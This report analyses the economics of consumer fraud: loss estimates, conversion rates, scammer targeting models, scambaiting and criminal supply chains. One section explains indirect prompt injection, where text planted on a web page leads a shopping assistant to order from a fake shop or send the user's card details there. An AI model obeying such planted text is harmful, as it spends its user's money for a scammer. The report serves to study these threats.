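# How manipulated AI assistants change the economics of consumer fraud

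## Consumer fraud and the ways an assistant can serve it

Consumer fraud is the use of deception to take money, or something that can be turned into money, from people in their private lives, such as shoppers, savers, job-seekers and people looking for a partner. Much of it now reaches victims through phones, social media and websites, and the scammers behind it run it as a business, buying advertising, renting websites, staffing call centres and paying money launderers. AI assistants are software built on language models that can hold a conversation and, increasingly, carry out tasks. Scammers use them to run their operations, and potential victims delegate shopping and paperwork to them.

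### Authorised payments and stolen credentials

In a scam, the victim makes the payment. For example, someone posing as a bank's security team persuades a customer to move savings to a "safe" account, and the customer logs in and sends the money. When the payment is a bank transfer, the industry calls it an authorised push payment. In credential theft, the thief obtains a password, a card number or a one-time code and makes the payment without the victim.

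Whether the victim authorised the payment affects who bears the loss. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) points out that an authorised payment comes from the account holder, on their usual device and with the correct password, so the usual warning signs are missing. The paper cites a US Senate investigation of the three largest banks that co-own Zelle, an American instant-payment network. In 2023 those banks reimbursed victims of unauthorised account fraud 38% of the time, down from 62% in 2019, and victims of authorised scams 12% of the time.

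Real cases often mix the two, because deception is also a good way to get a password. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a US poll, a quarter of adults said that a scam had tricked them into giving away personal information, and 17% said the same of money. Assistants make the two even harder to tell apart. If an assistant buys something its user never wanted, from the user's own device and with their saved card, the payment looks authorised to the bank, but the user would call it theft.

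### The size of the losses, and why nobody agrees on it

The newest official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime. In 2025 it received just over a million complaints, and complainants reported losing $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024 (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026).

That total is only a rough measure of consumer fraud. It leaves out victims who never filed a complaint, but includes ransomware, data breaches and $3.05 billion of business e-mail compromise, in which criminals divert wire transfers, mostly from companies. The FBI's narrower category of "cyber-enabled fraud" comes to $17.7 billion and still includes the business e-mail cases.

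The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, keeps its own database of reports from nearly 180 sources. It recorded $15.9 billion in losses for 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The database includes some of the FBI's complaints, so adding the FBI and FTC totals would count some losses twice.

The FTC (2025) estimated actual losses from reported ones using a study that matched customer records from nine of its enforcement cases against its complaint database. The study found that 2.0% of victims had complained in cases with an average loss under $1,000, and 6.7% had in cases with a higher average. The FTC divided reported losses by these rates. For 2024, the $154 million reported in losses under $1,000 becomes $7.7 billion, and the $12.6 billion reported in larger losses becomes about $188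 billion. The total, calculated from unrounded figures, is $195.9 billion.

The agency then repeated the calculation on the assumption that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had filed a report, and the estimate fell to $31.3 billion. The two estimates differ by more than $160 billion because they assume different reporting rates for large losses. The true rate is unknown, and the study can't supply it, because average losses in all nine cases were below $10,000. It has such a large effect on the estimate because 13% of the people who reported a loss in 2024 accounted for 93% of the dollars. In the cases the study did cover, the reporting rate rose with the size of the loss, so 6.7% is probably too low for six-figure losses and $195.9 billion is probably too high. The $31.3 billion estimate is almost certainly too low, because not every victim of a large fraud reports it.

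Surveys avoid the complaint problem by asking people directly. For its *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025), the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit whose members include banks and technology firms, surveyed 46,000 adults online in 42 markets. Of these, 23% said they had lost money, and the report put losses in those markets at $442 billion over twelve months. A year earlier, the alliance's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) gave a worldwide total of more than $1.03 trillion. The lower figure doesn't show that fraud fell by half, because between the two editions the alliance stopped extrapolating to the whole world and began deleting at least the top 2% of reported amounts in each country.

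The alliance estimated losses of $64.8 billion for the United States alone, very close to the estimate in Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026). The similar totals are weaker confirmation than they appear, because the two surveys differ by a factor of almost four on the number of victims and by a similar factor in the opposite direction on the average loss. The alliance found that 22% of American adults had lost money, at an average of $1,087 each. Gallup found that 5.8% had been victims, which implies an average of about $4,500.

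Gallup (2026) has the better sample because it drew its 5,173 respondents from a panel recruited by probability sampling, while the alliance filled quotas from an online panel. But only 5.8% of Gallup's respondents, about 300 people, were victims. A few people with very large losses can shift the average for a group that small, and the alliance's trimming removes such people altogether.

| Source | Losses | Whose, and when | Basis |
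|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | $20.9 billion | US complainants, including businesses, 2025 | Sum of complaints |
| The Spokesman-Review, on FTC data | $15.9 billion | US consumers, 2025 | Sum of complaints |
| FTC | $31.3 billion to $195.9 billion | US consumers, 2024 | Complaints scaled up by assumed reporting rates |
| Gallup | $68 billion | US adults, 2025 | Survey, scaled to the population |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance | $442 billion | Adults in 42 markets, twelve months to early 2025 | Survey, largest amounts removed |

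Totals also differ because studies define scams differently. The alliance's questionnaire counted unauthorised card use as a scam, along with donations to charities that the donor later suspected were fake. Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) used a different definition in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*. They excluded undelivered online purchases, which they classed as business fraud, and analysed the remaining 102,054 reports to the Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that collects complaints about companies.

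American consumers probably lose roughly $70 billion a year to fraud, though the upper end of that estimate is quite uncertain. The uneven distribution of losses is more useful than the total for judging what assistants change. Gallup put the median victim's loss at $500. An assistant that helped small frauds multiply could add millions of victims and barely change the national total, while one that helped a few thousand more investment scams succeed would raise it noticeably.

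### One fake shop, from advertisement to cash-out

Fake shops are among the common, low-value kinds of consumer fraud. In reports to the FTC, Americans say they lost money to online shopping fraud more often than to any other kind, and 17% of the scams in Gallup's survey began during a purchase on a website, compared with 15% that began with a phone call. Yet the FBI's category for goods that never arrive or sellers who never get paid accounts for $503 million in losses, about 2.4% of its total. The average loss per complaint in that category is close to $9,000, but this reflects who complains to the FBI more than what fake shops charge.

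Take an invented but ordinary example: a website that sells winter coats for $80 and has no coats.

The scammer first sets up an online shop by registering a web address, copying a shop template and somebody else's photographs, and arranging a way to take card payments. These costs come before any income. The scammer then pays for views or clicks on advertisements, typically on social media. The FTC found that among older Americans who lost money to a fraud that started on social media, shopping scams were the most common kind, at 31% of reports.

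The next stage is response. Most people scroll past the advertisement, a few click, and some of those put a coat in the basket or write to ask about sizes. Anyone who answers the approach is a responder, and a responder who loses money is a payer. Scammers waste much of their effort on responders who never pay.

The victim then pays, usually by card. The scam can also turn into credential theft, because the shop now has the card number. Two victims in the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's survey both reported their cases as shopping scams. One, in Italy, had paid for goods that never arrived. The other, in New Zealand, had found a card charged for a subscription they hadn't agreed to.

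After payment, the scammer stalls. The buyer gets an order confirmation, perhaps a tracking number, then apologies about customs. A buyer who paid by card can ask the bank for a chargeback, which reverses the payment and takes the money back from the merchant's side. The Italian buyer did get a refund from the bank. The scammer stalls because with each week of delay, fewer buyers dispute the charge in time.

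The last step is cash-out, in which the scammer turns the buyers' payments into money that is safe to spend. The card processor pays the shop's takings into a bank account. An account in the scammer's own name would make the scammer easy for police to identify, so the account often belongs to a money mule, a person who receives stolen money and passes it on. Some mules know what they are doing, but others are victims themselves. The FBI's definition of employment fraud covers people who believe they have a real job and launder money in the course of it. The mule or launderer keeps a cut and passes on the rest, often as cryptocurrency.

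When complaints pile up, the scammer abandons the shop and opens another with the same parts. Ma and colleagues linked over 30% of the incidents they studied to distinct campaigns through shared phone numbers, web addresses and e-mail accounts, and the largest campaign covered 3,809 incidents. Their data leave out fake shops, but the people who run them probably reuse resources as much as other scammers do.

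### What an assistant can reach

A chatbot that only answers questions can give bad advice, but an assistant with tools can also act on it. The assistant uses a language model that takes in the user's request and the contents of any open page as text, then outputs a next step, such as opening a link, filling in a field or pressing a button. Other software carries out the step and returns the result to the model as more text, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

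An assistant's abilities depend on what its user has connected. With a browser, it can use every account in which the user is still logged in. With an e-mail account, it can read receipts, correspondence, and the password-reset links and one-time codes that other companies send there, and it can write to the user's friends under the user's name. With saved payment details, it can complete a purchase. An assistant with all three can go from a search for winter coats to a paid order without any person having looked at the shop. Some products ask the user to confirm before money moves, but the user then sees a one-line summary instead of the website.

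### The same shop with three different assistants

A manipulated assistant is one that serves a scammer's interest, and it can come to do so in three ways.

A malicious assistant is one that the scammer has built, altered or instructed, and it works as the scammer intends. The coat seller might use it to write dozens of versions of the advertisement, answer questions about sizes, and reply politely to "where is my parcel?" in the buyer's own language until the deadline for a dispute has passed. Or the seller might offer the public a free bargain-finding assistant that steers people towards the fake shop.

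A hijacked assistant is a legitimate one that follows a third party's planted instructions instead of its user's. The usual method is indirect prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the web page it is reading as one stream of text. Developers label the parts and train the model to give the user priority, but there is no hard barrier like the one that can separate a program's commands from its data. The assistant may therefore follow instructions it finds on the page. The method is called "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the assistant and instead leaves text in a product review, an e-mail or a customer record for it to read. For example, a user asks for a comparison of coats from well-known brands, and the assistant opens a page with planted text and then orders from a fake shop or sends the user's card details there. The user had no part in the decision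 and may learn of it from the bank statement.

A deceived assistant also belongs to an honest user and is still working for that user, but it mistakes a fraudulent shop for a legitimate one. For example, a user asks for a warm coat under $100, and the assistant buys one from a shop with a low price, a professional-looking site and invented five-star reviews. A person might have made the same mistake on the same evidence. The assistant might instead recommend the shop to the user, who then pays, believing the assistant has checked it.

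Hijacking and deception can be hard to tell apart in practice, because in both cases the scammer works through text on a page they control. The useful test is whether the assistant is still working for the user when it pays. An assistant that believes a shop's false claim of ten thousand happy customers has been deceived, but it is still trying to answer the user's question. It has been hijacked if planted text makes it drop that question. The distinction matters for defence because a perfect barrier between instructions and data would end hijacking but would not make the assistant any better at recognising false claims.

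### Which part of the scammer's profit changes

A scammer's profit depends on how many people the scam reaches, how many respond, how many of those pay, how much of each payment is left after chargebacks and launderers' fees, and the costs of setting up the scam, reaching people and dealing with those who respond. Each kind of assistant should affect different factors. The malicious assistant is mainly cheap labour, so it should lower the cost of writing to people and dealing with those who answer. Experts quoted in CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* already say that AI makes practical some scams that would once have been too costly or laborious. The hijacked assistant removes the step at which a person hesitates, which could raise the share who pay, but only among people whose assistant reads the planted text and is able to make payments. The deceived assistant could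 raise or lower that share, depending on whether it is less or more careful than the shopper it replaces. None of the three obviously helps with cashing out, for which the scammer still needs a bank account and somebody willing to lend one.

These are expectations about direction. Official statistics don't yet show which terms each kind of assistant changes, or by how much. The FBI labeled 22,364 complaints "AI related" in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. The label means only that the complaint refers to artificial intelligence, so it would include a fake AI trading platform run entirely by hand but miss a victim who chatted with a language model for three weeks without suspecting it.

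## Conversion rates and the choice of victims

The factors in a scammer's profit fit into one equation:

Profit = N × [a × (q × G − h) − c] − F

The scammer contacts N people at a cost of c each. A share a of them respond, and each responder costs h to handle, mostly in time spent talking. A share q of the responders pay, and the scammer keeps G from each payer. The scammer also has fixed costs F, which don't grow with N.

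In a hypothetical campaign, a scammer sends a million messages at a tenth of a cent each, and one recipient in a thousand answers. A worker then spends $20 of paid time on each of the 1,000 responders, and twenty of them (2%) pay $2,000 each. The campaign takes in $40,000. After $20,000 for conversations, $1,000 for messages and $5,000 for fixed costs, the profit is $14,000.

The average responder here brings in q × G, or $40, and costs $20. If only 1% of responders paid, the average responder would bring in just the $20 that the conversation cost, and the scammer would lose the $6,000 spent on messages and fixed costs. Sending more messages would increase the loss. A responder is therefore worth pursuing only if q × G exceeds h. If a payer sends $2,000 and a conversation costs $20, the chance of payment must be higher than 1 in 100. If the conversation costs two cents, the chance only has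 to be higher than 1 in 100,000.

### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million e-mails

Outsiders rarely learn a or q, because only the scammer knows how many people got the message and how many paid. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured conversion from inside Storm, a botnet, which is a large group of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Some of the infected machines sent spam, and others, called proxies, relayed orders from the criminals' own servers. The researchers infected eight of their own machines so that Storm would use them as proxies. They then altered the orders so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised websites. Storm would have sent the same volume of e-mail without the study.

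The largest campaign Kanich and colleagues followed advertised an online pharmacy, mainly for "male-enhancement" drugs, over 26 days in March and April 2008. Visitors to the researchers' copy of the pharmacy site could browse and fill a basket, but the "Checkout" button led to an error page. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
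|---|---|---|
| E-mails assigned for sending | 347,590,389 | |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.013% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.27% |

Most of the e-mails were lost before anyone could read them. Three-quarters never reached a mail server, because the address was dead or the server refused mail from blacklisted machines. Spam filters then caught most of the rest. The researchers couldn't count how many messages reached an inbox across the whole campaign, but they had added their own test accounts to Storm's address lists. None of the pharmacy e-mails aimed at their Hotmail accounts reached the inbox, compared with 0.0017% at Yahoo and 0.0068% at Gmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department, on a slightly lenient setting, let through 0.13%.

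The result was one sale for every 12.4 million e-mails, or one for every 376 site visits. The rate per e-mail depends heavily on filters, so the rate per visit is the better guide to how people behave once they have seen an offer. The rate per visit also depends on what the site asks people to do. In two other Storm campaigns, the e-mails invited people to download a program for viewing an electronic postcard. The real program was malware, which the researchers replaced with a harmless file. About 8.3% of visitors ran it, some thirty times the share who tried to buy drugs. The rate at which people click, download or hand over details is therefore a poor estimate of the rate at which they pay.

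The 28 baskets totaled $2,731.88, or just under $8 for every million e-mails. A pharmacy's advertisers typically kept about half of each sale, and hired spammers charged a little under $80 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues calculated that hired delivery would have had to be twenty times cheaper for the campaign to be worthwhile. They concluded that Storm's operators were probably selling the drugs themselves, using a botnet they already owned. In the campaign equation, h was close to zero because customers ordered through a web page, so profit depended on c. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity and that the whole pharmacy business took in around $7,000 a day.

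With only 28 sales, chance alone could have put the count anywhere from about 19 to 40. The team also could not know whether the customers' cards would have worked. More important for fraud, these customers wanted a product. Liu, Kappos and colleagues (2024) note in *Give and Take* that e-mail spam made its money from the volume of orders, including repeat orders, and few customers reorder from a seller that sent them nothing. The 2008 figure is a sales rate for unsolicited advertising, and Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying it to other settings.

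### Conversion rates for outright scams

In a cryptocurrency giveaway scam, a website, often with a celebrity's face on it, promises to send back double whatever the visitor pays in, and then sends nothing. Liu and colleagues matched giveaway posts on Twitter and livestreams on YouTube with payments to the scammers' cryptocurrency addresses, which are visible on a public ledger. On Twitter, 0.12% of the tweets produced a payer, but the team had no record of how many people saw each tweet. The YouTube data are more useful because they include view counts. About one in 26,000 views (0.0039%) produced a payer.

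The researchers counted a payment only if it arrived within a week of a tweet, or during a livestream or the eight hours after it. That rule excluded more than half of the payments to the addresses. Victims who had found the site another way probably sent some of those, and scammers moving their own money may have sent others, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The sample includes only scams found through the team's keywords and an earlier list of scam sites.

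Liu and colleagues compare their rates with the one from 2008 and find giveaways far more effective than spam. They suggest that people know less about cryptocurrency fraud, and that stories of sudden crypto wealth make a giveaway believable. Filtering could instead explain much of the gap, because a livestream view means that the pitch reached a screen, whereas most of Storm's e-mails never reached an inbox. If every mail provider had let through 0.13%, as the department's filter did, about 455,000 pharmacy e-mails would have arrived, and the 28 sales would work out at one in 16,000, a higher rate than that of the livestreams. The assumed 0.13% probably makes the spammers' rate look too high, since many small mail domains in 2008 seemed to have no effective filter. Still, the calculation shows that the rate per e-mail sent reveals little about the readers.

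Giveaway payers traced to Twitter sent about $5,100 each on average, and those traced to YouTube about $4,800, but a few large payments raised these averages. Half of the Twitter total came from 24 of 671 payments, and half of the YouTube total came from 20 of 638. Of the 258 Twitter-promoted sites whose addresses the team could follow, 137 received no payments. G is therefore an average that a small operator may never reach.

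The best evidence on scams that involve talking to somebody comes from an experiment in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) simulated a scam on 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was almost 86. All belonged to a long-running study of ageing, and nobody had warned them. The researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force", which sent letters and e-mails and then telephoned about suspicious activity on the person's Social Security and Medicare file.

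Of the 644 people contacted, 441 neither answered the phone nor called in. Another 97 talked but were sceptical. The remaining 106, or 16.4% of the total, counted as converted, although going along with the call was enough to be counted. About 12% of all participants gave personal information, and close to 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. E-mail was much less effective than the telephone. Of the 223 people with an address on file, eight clicked on the link.

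The caller never asked for money, so these rates don't show how many people would have paid. Yu and colleagues think that real scammers would do better, because they apply pressure and impersonate agencies that exist. The participants were also better educated than most people of their age. But people who have let researchers assess them every year are probably readier than most to cooperate with a polite caller from an official-sounding body, which would raise the rates.

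Gallup found that 5.8% of American adults were scam victims in 2025, and AP-NORC found that 58% receive scam attempts daily. Together, these figures give a rough success rate for all scams. If those 58% each get exactly one attempt a day and everyone else gets none, the average adult gets about 212 a year, and roughly one attempt in 3,650 succeeds. Many people get several a day, which would make the true rate lower, but people can report only the attempts and losses that they recognised as scams.

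Complaint databases are a worse guide to conversion rates, because people who lost money have more reason to complain. Suppose a scam reaches 10,000 people and 1% of them pay. If 6.7% of payers complain (the higher of the FTC's two reporting rates) and 0.1% of non-payers do, about seven payers and ten non-payers would file a report. Around 40% of complainants would then have lost money, forty times the true conversion rate.

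| Source | Approach | Stage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanich and colleagues | Pharmacy spam | E-mail to attempted purchase | 0.0000081% |
| Kanich and colleagues | Pharmacy spam | Site visit to attempted purchase | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | Giveaway livestream | View to payment | 0.0039% |
| Liu and colleagues | Giveaway tweet | Tweet to payment | 0.12% |
| Yu and colleagues | Simulated call from an official, older adults | Contact to giving personal information | About 12% |

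### Why an implausible story can pay

Pharmacies and giveaway sites need no conversation, but a "Nigerian" e-mail scam does. The sender offers a share of a hidden fortune, later asks for fees to release it, and has to write to every person who answers, often for weeks. In an online catalogue of scam e-mails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and a further 34% named another West African country, long after "Nigerian scam" had become a stock phrase. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that telling such an implausible story helps the scammer.

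The invented campaign shows how that could happen. Suppose a more believable message doubles the number of responders to 2,000 and brings in five more payers. Income rises from $40,000 to $50,000, but the conversations now cost $40,000 instead of $20,000. Profit falls from $14,000 to $4,000 because the extra conversations, nearly all with people who never pay, cost more than the five new payers bring in.

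Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, put this in general form. Out of N people, a share d are viable, meaning that they would pay if the scammer pursued them. The scammer can't see who is viable but has some clues, and pursues everyone who looks promising enough. This cut-off lets in a share t of the viable targets and a share f of the others. Leaving aside the cost of messages and fixed costs, profit is

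N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × h]

This is the campaign equation with the responders split into two groups. The share of people who respond, a, equals d × t + (1 − d) × f, and q is the fraction of responders who are viable. The equations differ only in that Herley's G is already net of the cost of handling the payer, so h applies only to people who don't pay. This difference barely matters when a payer is worth at least a hundred times the cost of a conversation.

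Now let the scammer relax the cut-off slightly, so that t rises by a small amount Δt and f by Δf. The additional payers bring in N × d × Δt × G, and the additional time-wasters cost N × (1 − d) × Δf × h. Relaxing the cut-off pays until these two amounts are equal, which happens where

Δt/Δf = ((1 − d)/d) × (h/G)

Herley gives the same condition, with C as his symbol for h. The left-hand side is the slope of a curve that plots t against f. The curve starts steeply, because the most promising people include many viable targets, and flattens as the scammer moves on to weaker prospects. When the right-hand side is high, the scammer therefore does best to stop early. Most viable targets then escape because the scammer has no affordable way of telling them apart from everyone else.

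The wording of a Nigerian scam e-mail helps determine which people the scammer spends effort on. Sending the e-mail costs almost nothing, and the expense begins with the first reply. Anyone who has seen such an e-mail before, looks up the story or asks a relative will probably drop out eventually, so the scammer is much better off if they never reply. An absurd story discourages them from replying. Herley accepts that a more sensible story would also attract more viable targets, but argues that it would still earn less.

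The same self-selection may have occurred in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. Of the 17 people who phoned the fake agency, 12 converted, compared with about half of those who answered its calls. People who make the effort to respond seem to be better prospects, though 17 people are too few to prove it.

Critics have objected to Herley's description of the ideal target as gullible. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a blog post responding to the paper, cites the linguist Ottenheimer, who said that the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. She gave no count, but even if she was right, the mathematics would still hold. The model requires only that some people will pay and that the message puts off most of the rest, so the victims can be overconfident rather than naive.

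Giveaway scams fit this explanation less well. Their websites take payments automatically, so h is almost zero and the scammer has no reason to repel anyone, yet an offer to double people's money is about as implausible as a Nigerian fortune. Some scams are outlandish simply because they promise a fortune. Scammers who copy a template that once worked would also produce implausible e-mails without considering handling costs. Herley explains why an absurd story can be profitable, but he presents no data on scammers' earnings to show that this is why they use one.

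### What changes when conversation gets cheap

Under the formula, the slope at the best cut-off falls in proportion to h, the cost of a conversation. Suppose one person in a thousand is viable (d = 0.1%) and a payer is worth $2,000. If a conversation costs $20, the slope is 999 × 0.01, or about 10. It falls to about 1 at $2 and about 0.01 at two cents.

Turning these slopes into numbers of people requires an assumption about how well the scammer can pick targets. One of the curves Herley uses describes a scammer who, given one viable and one non-viable person, identifies the viable one 90% of the time. The following results are calculated by applying this curve to a population of a million.

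| | h = $20 | h = $2 | h = $0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the best cut-off | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Viable targets pursued, out of 1,000 | 358 | 818 | Nearly all |
| Non-viable targets pursued, out of 999,000 | 14,800 | 182,000 | 948,000 |
| Share of those pursued who pay (q) | 2.4% | 0.45% | 0.1% |
| Income minus handling costs | $0.42 million | $1.27 million | $1.98 million |

When a conversation costs $20, nearly two-thirds of the people who would have paid never hear from the scammer again, but at two cents the scammer talks to almost everybody. Cutting the cost from $20 to $2 adds 460 payers, and cutting it another hundredfold, to two cents, adds only about 180. Two cents is an assumption and may be too low for scams that still need a person to close the deal, but the cut to $2 alone would produce most of the new victims.

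When scammers become less selective about whom they pursue, the conversion rate per responder falls from 2.4% to 0.1%, but the number of victims almost triples. An investigator who saw the rate fall might wrongly conclude that the public was getting harder to fool.

When conversation is cheap, scammers also no longer have a reason to open with an absurd story. At two cents per responder, the believable message in the invented campaign earns about $44,000 and the implausible one about $34,000, so the ranking reverses. The scammer can write something that an ordinary careful person might answer, then use the conversation to sort the responders. A better story might also persuade people who would never have paid otherwise. That would raise d, which the table holds fixed, so the number of victims would rise by more than the table shows.

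Small operators also benefit from cheaper conversations. Herley pointed out that the strategy with the highest average profit can ruin a scammer with little money. If one payer brings in enough to cover a thousand conversations, a scammer using the most profitable cut-off has a 37% chance of finding no payer in the first thousand attempts. At $20 per attempt, the scammer would lose $20,000 without knowing whether the cause was bad luck or a bad plan. Herley therefore expected poor scammers to be far more cautious than the most profitable strategy requires and to approach only the most likely targets. He also thought they would struggle to learn which targets were viable, because that requires studying many past victims. At two cents per attempt, a thousand failures cost $20, so the scammer can afford to be patient and to experiment.

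The model assumes a single scammer. If many scammers broaden their targeting at the same time, they will compete for the same thousand people. The formula also treats G as fixed, but almost three times as many payers means almost three times as many payments to cash out. If mule accounts are scarce, G will fall as the campaign grows, and the scammer will not achieve the results in the last column of the table.

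### Age, isolation and earlier losses

Scammers choose whom to approach, and scripts about pensions and benefits are plainly meant for older people. Yu and colleagues report that government impersonation accounted for 3,383 of the 8,402 complaints that a US Senate hotline for older people received between 2015 and 2020. It is much less clear that older people are more likely to pay. An earlier review, which Yu and colleagues cite, estimated that 1 in 18 older Americans without cognitive impairment (5.6%) falls victim to fraud each year, almost the same as Gallup's 5.8% for adults of all ages. The two figures use different definitions and come from different years, and all 12 studies in the review had a moderate to high risk of bias, but they don't support the idea that old age by itself makes people easy victims. Older people may still be attractive targets because their savings make G larger.

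Age made no significant difference in the Chicago experiment. The average age in each group, whether people hung up, argued or went along, was about 86. Because nearly all the participants were old, the result is weak evidence of how they would compare with people of 40. Loneliness and social network size made no difference either. That is more surprising, since advice on fraud so often stresses isolation, but the experiment involved only one short telephone call. Loneliness could matter far more in a romance scam, where the scammer offers months of company.

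Research on the social side of fraud is thin. *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?* reports that most studies of older victims have looked at exploitation by carers and have lacked data on how victims live. It compares online-fraud victims aged 18 to 54 with older ones. The term "guardian" comes from routine activity theory in criminology, in which a crime needs an offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone able to step in. A spouse in the next room or a bank clerk might be such a guardian.

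The groups in Chicago did differ in knowledge. Those who went along with the caller were less aware of scams than the others, even when Yu and colleagues left out people with dementia. Those who went along also scored 73% on a test of financial literacy, against 80% for the sceptics. Only 4% of the sceptics had dementia, compared with 14% both of those who went along and of those who never engaged. Dementia seems to make people worse at challenging a scammer but also less likely to pick up the phone.

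Differences between countries in the 2008 spam study also suggest that circumstances matter more than character. Users in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria were the most likely to click, and users in the United States were the least likely. The pattern was much the same for drug spam and postcard spam, so Kanich and colleagues attributed it to spam filters and public education rather than national tastes.

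Past victims are a special case, because a scammer can know who they are. Herley suggests that people who have fallen for a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for a "recovery" scam, in which somebody offers to get the lost money back for a fee. Suppose that 5% of the people on a list of past victims would pay again, that each payer yields $2,000, and that each conversation costs $20. By Herley's formula, calling everybody on the list earns $81 per name, while calling the general public at random, with one viable person in a thousand, loses $18 per name. If a conversation costs two cents instead, the scammer no longer needs the list to make a profit, because random calling earns about $2 per name, though the list still earns about fifty times as much.

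The 5% is an invented figure. Evidence that victims are generally easier to fool a second time is weaker than the trade in their names might suggest. In the Chicago experiment, 6.7% of the people who went along with the caller reported an earlier fraud, compared with 12.6% of the sceptics and 8.5% of those who never engaged. These differences could be due to chance, since only 56 participants reported any earlier fraud, and people who never realised they had lost money to fraud wouldn't have reported it. A list of past victims may be valuable simply because the telephone numbers work, the people on it have had money to send, and a recovery scam makes sense only to somebody with a loss to recover.

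### Wasting the scammer's time

Scambaiters pretend to be victims to keep scammers busy. Enthusiasts have done this by hand for years, and several companies now use language models to do it at scale. In the campaign equation, a baiter is a responder who will never pay and talks for as long as possible. Baiters therefore lower q and raise the average h.

Herley proposed adding fake victims deliberately, because his model suggests that scammers are very sensitive to the density of viable targets. In one of his examples, cutting the density from 1% to 0.1% reduces the share of the population who become victims 45-fold. But using fakes to dilute the real targets tenfold also makes the population ten times larger, so the number of real victims falls only about 4.5-fold. It would also take nine convincing fakes for every real person the scammer might contact, unless the fakes answered much more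 often than people do.

Far fewer baiters could be enough to make the campaign unprofitable if the scammer is human. In the invented campaign, each genuine responder brings in $40 and each conversation costs $20. If baiters talk for as long as everyone else, the campaign stops making money once they are half of the responders. If each baiter talks for ten times as long and costs $200, a share of 9% is enough. If a language model does the talking instead, at two cents for a genuine responder and twenty cents for a baiter, baiters would have to make up 99.5% of responders. Time-wasting therefore stops working as a way of raising the scammer's costs once conversations are nearly free.

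Satyam and colleagues report a result that seems more hopeful, but it assumes costs far from those of running a language model. They simulated conversations between automated scammers and automated baiters, in which each scammer tried to work out whether the other side was real. The scammers' average profit turned negative when baiters made up between 55% and 60% of their contacts. The simulation sets the cost of each exchange with a baiter at a twentieth of the value of a successful scam, so a typical conversation of ten exchanges costs half a payment, or $1,000 if a victim would pay $2,000. Conversations with real victims cost nothing. These settings may suit a skilled human scammer, who misses other opportunities while talking to a bot.

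When the researchers cut the cost of conversation to as little as an eighth of the original, the simulated scammers' average earnings per conversation rose by 37%. The test also showed that baiting can be used to identify mule accounts. With cheaper conversation, the scammers stopped abandoning doubtful conversations, whose average length grew from 9.9 exchanges to 13.4. This gave the baiters more time to ask where to send the money, and the share who obtained the details of a mule account rose from 22% to 32%. Because the scammers had only 50 accounts, they ran out after 543 conversations instead of 758.

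The simulation's assumptions also favor the defenders, because each exposed account closes at once and the scammers can't buy another. With perfect bot detection by scammers and no improvement in the bots' acting, the share of baiters who got account details dropped to 2.4%, although better acting reversed part of the drop. When the same number of baiters faced a scammer who contacted eight times as many people, the scammer's earnings per conversation nearly doubled, and the accounts lasted for almost four times as many conversations.

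At least some evidence from real scams shows that baiters can get payment details. Satyam and colleagues based part of their model on a deployment in which a language model held more than 2,600 conversations with scammers. About 32% of the conversations that developed far enough produced payment details, after ten exchanges on average. Replacing an account costs a scammer more than replacing a conversation, but the scammer only has to replace the account if a bank acts on the bot's report before the account has served its purpose.

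## The fraud supply chain and its prices

Scammers who lose a mule account can usually find another, because most of what a fraud needs is for sale. In the 1990s a spammer had to send the e-mail, build the shop, store the goods and take the payments. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) reviews a decade of research on criminal markets and describes how a dozen separate parties might share that work instead. Its main example is a spammer who sells counterfeit handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts from a merchant, who pays other suppliers for internet addresses, phone numbers and workers to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Somebody else provides the web address and hosting. An "affiliate programme" runs the shop, takes the card payment, ships the handbag and pays the spammer a commission.

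Buying the parts of a fraud separately makes it easy to start, but it also makes the scammer depend on strangers. A part is a chokepoint if few firms provide it and it is hard to replace, even if it is cheap. A scammer can cheaply replace a web address in minutes, but would find it much harder to replace a bank willing to process card payments for a dubious shop.

Most published prices are asking prices, which sellers can set as they like. Thomas and colleagues found that the main CAPTCHA-solving services charged $1 to $2 per thousand solutions, while others asked for more than $20. They also did not determine how many criminals buy from these markets.

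### Target data, accounts and phone numbers

A scammer first needs people to contact. In *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a 2026 commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, Tom Robinson names data breaches, data brokers and social media scraping as the main sources. The price of a contact list is hard to determine because it depends on how many entries work. In *The Tricks of the Trade*, Iedemska, Stringhini and colleagues translated the manual that the developers of Cutwail, a botnet for hire, gave their customers. The manual advised spammers to check their lists for dead addresses and to favour paid e-mail accounts, whose owners were more likely to read their mail.

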